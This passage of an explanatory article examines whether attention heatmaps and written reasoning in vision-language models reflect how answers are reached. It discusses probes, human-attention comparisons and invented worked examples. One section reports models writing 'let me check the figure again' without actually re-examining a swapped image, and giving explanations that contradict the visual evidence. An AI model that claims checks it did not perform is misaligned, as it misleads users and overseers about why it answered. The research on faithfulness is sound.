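| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A probe trained on the complete attention maps of all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 reached 0.725. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness, though not in a form that a person could spot in a heatmap. Comparing this score with the hidden-state probe's 0.956 may understate how much information there is. The attention probe had 18,432 inputs, compared with 4,096 for the hidden-state probe, and only 600 examples to learn from if it used 60% of the POPE questions, as the paper's split implies. The hidden-state probe's lead also isn't universal, since it scored only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

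Masking the most attended patches nevertheless lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points. Mann and colleagues report no control that masks random patches, so part of that drop may come from hiding almost a third of the image.

These results are compatible, because a model has to retrieve the evidence and then interpret it correctly. Here is an invented set of 100 questions:

| | Attention on the evidence | Attention elsewhere |
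|---|---|---|
| 70 right answers | 63 | 7 |
| 30 wrong answers | 27 | 3 |

The model attends to the evidence for 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, so where it attends doesn't help predict which answers are right. Hiding the evidence could still make most of the 63 right answers in the first column wrong. The 27 wrong answers below them are the cases that Liu and colleagues describe. A hidden state can better separate right answers from wrong ones because it also contains the result of the interpretation, including the answer the model is about to give.

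A correlation of zero can also come from mixing different kinds of questions. Suppose that on 100 questions about objects, accuracy is 80% with sharp attention and 60% with diffuse attention, and that on 100 questions about whole scenes these accuracies are reversed. If half of each group has sharp attention, the correlation is 0.22 for objects, −0.22 for scenes and zero overall. Mann and colleagues suggest something similar for LLaVA-1.5. In about 15% of the failures they inspected, attention was tightly focused on the right object. In about 22% of correct cases it was scattered, mostly on questions such as "Is this a rainy day?" They say the sample came from POPE, but POPE asks only about objects, so it is unclear which questions the 22% covers.

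Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same correlations on the same 3,090 questions, so their paper is not a replication. They say they don't claim to have discovered that attention can be unfaithful. The two papers give different scores for PaliGemma's hidden-state probe on a set of open-ended questions, 0.834 in one and 0.738 in the other.

Attention can be sharply focused on the wrong part of an image. *Information-Regularized Attention for Visual-Centric Reasoning* (2026) measured how well attention overlapped with annotated objects and found a rank correlation of 0.28 with the quality of the model's output, after training meant to improve its attention. That accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks. *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Qwen3-VL, found that the amount of attention on the image consistently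 separated right from wrong answers, while its spatial precision did not. Location may matter a little on some tasks, but in neither study was its relation to answer quality strong enough to judge a single answer.

### Maps that resemble human attention

A map may also seem trustworthy because it highlights what a person would look at. Many later comparisons use data that Das, Agrawal and colleagues collected for *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering* (2016). They showed online workers a blurred photo, a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible so that someone else could answer. A second group, who saw only the partly sharpened photos, answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for the original photos. The sharpened regions were therefore nearly sufficient for answering, but they may not match where people's eyes would go.

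The best VQA model's maps had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the human maps, compared with 0.62 between different people's maps. A saliency model, which predicts where people look in a photo when they have no question to answer, reached 0.50, but a map that was brightest in the center reached 0.46. When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps without a preference for the center, the saliency model's correlation fell to −0.06 and the best VQA model's to 0.11. Comparisons with human attention therefore need a center map as a baseline.

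Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, repeated the comparison with ViLBERT, a two-stream transformer that uses boxes from an object detector. They averaged its attention over heads and question words and found a correlation of 0.43 with the human maps. Then they shuffled the words of each question. For one photo, "What color is the floor?" became "Is color floor what the?" The model still answered "brown", and the correlation for that photo went from 0.548 to 0.556.

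Across the whole set, shuffling the question's words hardly changed the similarity to human maps, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 60.2%. Replacing the question with one from a different photo lowered accuracy to 10.8% and clearly reduced the similarity. Removing nouns reduced the similarity most, followed by prepositions and pronouns, while removing other word classes had little effect. Sikarwar and Kreiman conclude that keywords drive the model's attention and that the question's meaning plays little role.

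The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes further than the measurement, which compared each map with a human map and not with the map for the unshuffled question. If two maps each have a correlation of 0.43 with a third, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.62 to 1. Averaging over words and heads would also hide a head that responds to word order. The experiment does show that a map can stay just as similar to a human map while the model loses 16 points of accuracy.

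Later results make similarity to human attention look even less useful as a sign of good reasoning. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) compared the focus regions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-OV with the 2016 human attention maps and found correlations of about −0.20, lower than those of the much older VQA networks.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, recorded the eye movements of 49 people looking at 200 photos. Some described the scene, and others described what a person in it was paying attention to. The team trained four captioning models on the same data for both tasks. Two wrote their captions with an LSTM, a recurrent network, and two with a transformer:

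| | Similarity to human gaze, as a share of the similarity between people | Correlation between a model's maps for the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM models | 81% to 89% | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Transformer models | 47% to 74% | 0.34 and 0.35 |
| People | 100% | 0.66 |

The LSTM models' attention maps were more human-like than the transformers', even though Christian and colleagues had picked the transformer heads that matched human gaze best. But the LSTM maps were diffuse and changed less between tasks than people's gaze did. A model can therefore match human attention fairly well even if its map barely depends on the task.

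Models also have no single human standard to match. In *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people answered 66.9% of questions correctly when they saw the photo for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Their gaze presumably also differed between the two conditions.

*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked a model where it would look and found that the points in its answers shifted with the task in much the same way as human fixations. Those points are part of the model's output, so they can't confirm what its attention maps show.

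### Written reasoning that doesn't match the image

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text is a second account, alongside the attention map, of how the model reached its answer. If the text mentions a blue car and attention falls on the car, the two accounts seem to confirm each other.

Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-Faith Bench*, tested models' written reasoning with 3,000 pairs of photos. The photos in each pair differed by up to five edits, each of which changed an object's color, removed an object or moved one. Twelve models had to find and explain the differences. GLM-4.5V noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but scored only 58.3% on how well its reasoning matched the actual changes.

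They also asked models, in separate questions, whether two photos were the same and whether they were different. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so on 23.0% of easy pairs and 12.2% of hard ones. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it did better on hard pairs, because a model that misses the change can consistently say that the photos are the same.

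Lv and colleagues compare attention maps with the text and describe two kinds of failure. In perceptual blindness, the model hardly attends to the changed region and seems to guess. In perception-reasoning dissociation, it attends to the right region but describes it wrongly. They give examples of both but don't report how common each is.

They interpret the second kind as rationalization, in which the model makes up a plausible explanation that overrides the visual evidence. The map alone can't establish this. If a model attends to a blue car and writes "red", the image encoder may have represented the color badly, or later layers may have failed to use a good representation. Attention would fall on the car in both cases. Asking only for the car's color, or training a probe to read the color from the car's visual tokens, would help distinguish an encoder error from a later one.

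In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models really check the image when their text includes a sentence such as "let me check the figure again". They let a model reason about one image, added a sentence of this kind to its text and secretly replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. A model that really checked should notice the change. They made 800 image pairs from existing benchmarks, mainly on mathematics, and tested 15 models. The table shows accuracy on the new image for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The "Thinking" versions are trained to reason at length, unlike the "Instruct" versions.

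| Model | New image from the start | Image swapped, model "checks" | Image swapped, user asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| 8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| 235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| 235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The Thinking versions were the most accurate without the swap but did worst after it. They recovered most of the loss when the user asked them in a new turn to look again, so they could still use the new image after all that text. Swapping the image where the model had written "wait" or something similar unprompted gave equally poor results in the Thinking versions and worse results in the Instruct versions.

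Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. In one layer of the 8B Thinking model, the score for attention to the image rose from 2.54 to 4.98 after the model's own sentence, and from 1.80 to 6.49 after the user's request. They call the first change negligible, although the score almost doubled. An analyst who took that increase as proof that the model was checking the image when it wrote "let me check" would usually have been wrong.

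They then doubled the attention weights on the image in every head and layer while the model continued its text. The 8B Thinking model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%, which recovers a little under half of the loss. This is good evidence that low attention to the image contributes to the failure. The gain could come from better use of the image or from less attention to the outdated text, because raising the image's share of attention can lower the text's share. The size of the effect fits Osaka and colleagues' finding that a model may stop depending on the image once the facts it needs are in its own text.

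### Do reasoning models attend less to the image?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that attention to visual tokens falls as the reasoning gets longer, and *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) describes the same pattern, a bias toward the model's own text. *Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) found that reasoning models attend less to the image than the models they were built from. In the Princeton thesis, however, the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL attended more to the image than the Instruct versions, but less precisely, and mostly during the reasoning rather than the final answer.

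The way a study adds up attention can affect its result. Suppose every token always has the same score. With 300 image tokens and 100 text tokens, the image gets 75% of the attention in a row. After the model has written 1,000 more tokens, the image's share per row falls to 300/1,400, or 21%, even though the scores have not changed. But the image's total over all 1,000 rows is about 50 times what it would be for a 10-token answer. This difference between per-token and total attention may explain some of the disagreement between the studies, which also used different models and tasks.

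A falling share is therefore weak evidence that a model is neglecting the image, and errors may have other causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) names "divergent thinking" as a key cause of invented content. In *Seeing Through the Chain*, when the reasoning contained no invented content, the answer almost always contained none either, so checking the facts in the written reasoning against the photo may reveal more about an answer than the heatmap does.

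### Inferences within reach

Some conclusions do follow from a map, or at least from its list of columns:

| Observation | Reasonable inference | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No box covers the knife | the model had no separate token for the whole knife | look for boxes around its parts |
| "knife" draws on the knife in the same head across many photos, and other nouns don't | that head may associate the word with the object | block the link and compare with a control |
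| "holding" draws on a television and the answer is "remote control" | the television may have influenced the answer | remove the television's box and ask again |

The first inference is the firmest, but it requires a model with detector boxes. The second is a possible association. The third is a hypothesis, useful because the next step could disprove it. An example is the hypothesis about the heads that focused on "both" in the knives and pizzas case.

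### Two procedures with the same map

Comparison, negation, counting and multi-step logic depend on what the model does with information after attention has moved it. Suppose a model with a single attention head is asked, "Is the knife to the left of the plate?" Each box has a value with three numbers: how much it resembles a knife, how much it resembles a plate, and its horizontal position from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. In this invented example, the knife's value is (1, 0, 0.2) and the plate's is (0, 1, 0.7).

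The word "knife" puts 0.9 of its attention on the knife and 0.1 on the plate, and the word "plate" does the reverse. These weights depend only on what the objects are, so they stay the same if the photo is mirrored. The rest of the model can produce an answer in two ways. It can compare positions and answer "yes" if the third number is larger for "plate" than for "knife", or it can answer "yes" whenever it finds both objects.

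| | Original photo | Mirrored photo |
|---|---|---|
| Output for "knife" | (0.9, 0.1, 0.25) | (0.9, 0.1, 0.75) |
| Output for "plate" | (0.1, 0.9, 0.65) | (0.1, 0.9, 0.35) |
| Answer from comparing positions | yes | no |
| Answer from finding both objects | yes | yes |

Both procedures give the right answer for the original photo, with identical attention maps, but only the first involves spatial reasoning. An analyst who sees "knife" linked to the knife and "plate" to the plate can't tell which procedure the model used, but can find out by mirroring the photo and asking again.

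In practice, a model that compares positions might have attention heads that a model using the shortcut lacks, so their maps could differ. They don't have to, because no layer's map includes the value vectors or what the feed-forward layers compute from them.

Negated questions have the same problem. "Is there a knife?" and "Is there no knife?" both require the model to look for a knife, but their correct answers are opposite. If "knife" also attends to "no", the model has moved information about the negation to that position. The map doesn't show whether a later layer uses that information to reverse the answer.

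Counts are even harder to read from an attention map, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention. If one knife has the value (4, 0) and gets all the attention, the head's output is (4, 0). If three identical knives get a third each, the output is still (4, 0), so it doesn't reflect the count. If we add a sink with the same score as each knife and a value of zero, one knife gives (2, 0) and three give (3, 0). The output now carries some information about the count, but through the weight left on the sink, which many heatmaps omit. A map with the right number of bright spots also doesn't show that the model counted them. Mann and colleagues describe a photo of three baseball players in which LLaVA-1.5's attention formed three separate clumps, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 92%.

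When a question takes several steps to answer, more procedures can fit the same map. For "What color is the cup next to the knife?", a model might find the knife, look for the cup beside it and read its color. If the photo has only one cup, the model could also go straight to the cup and ignore the knife. In both cases, "knife" could be linked to the knife and "cup" to the cup, with the links appearing in the expected order across layers. Adding a second cup of another color, far from the knife, makes the two procedures give different answers at least some of the time. If the model still names the right color across many such photos, it must be using the knife's position somehow, though this doesn't show the order in which it took the steps.
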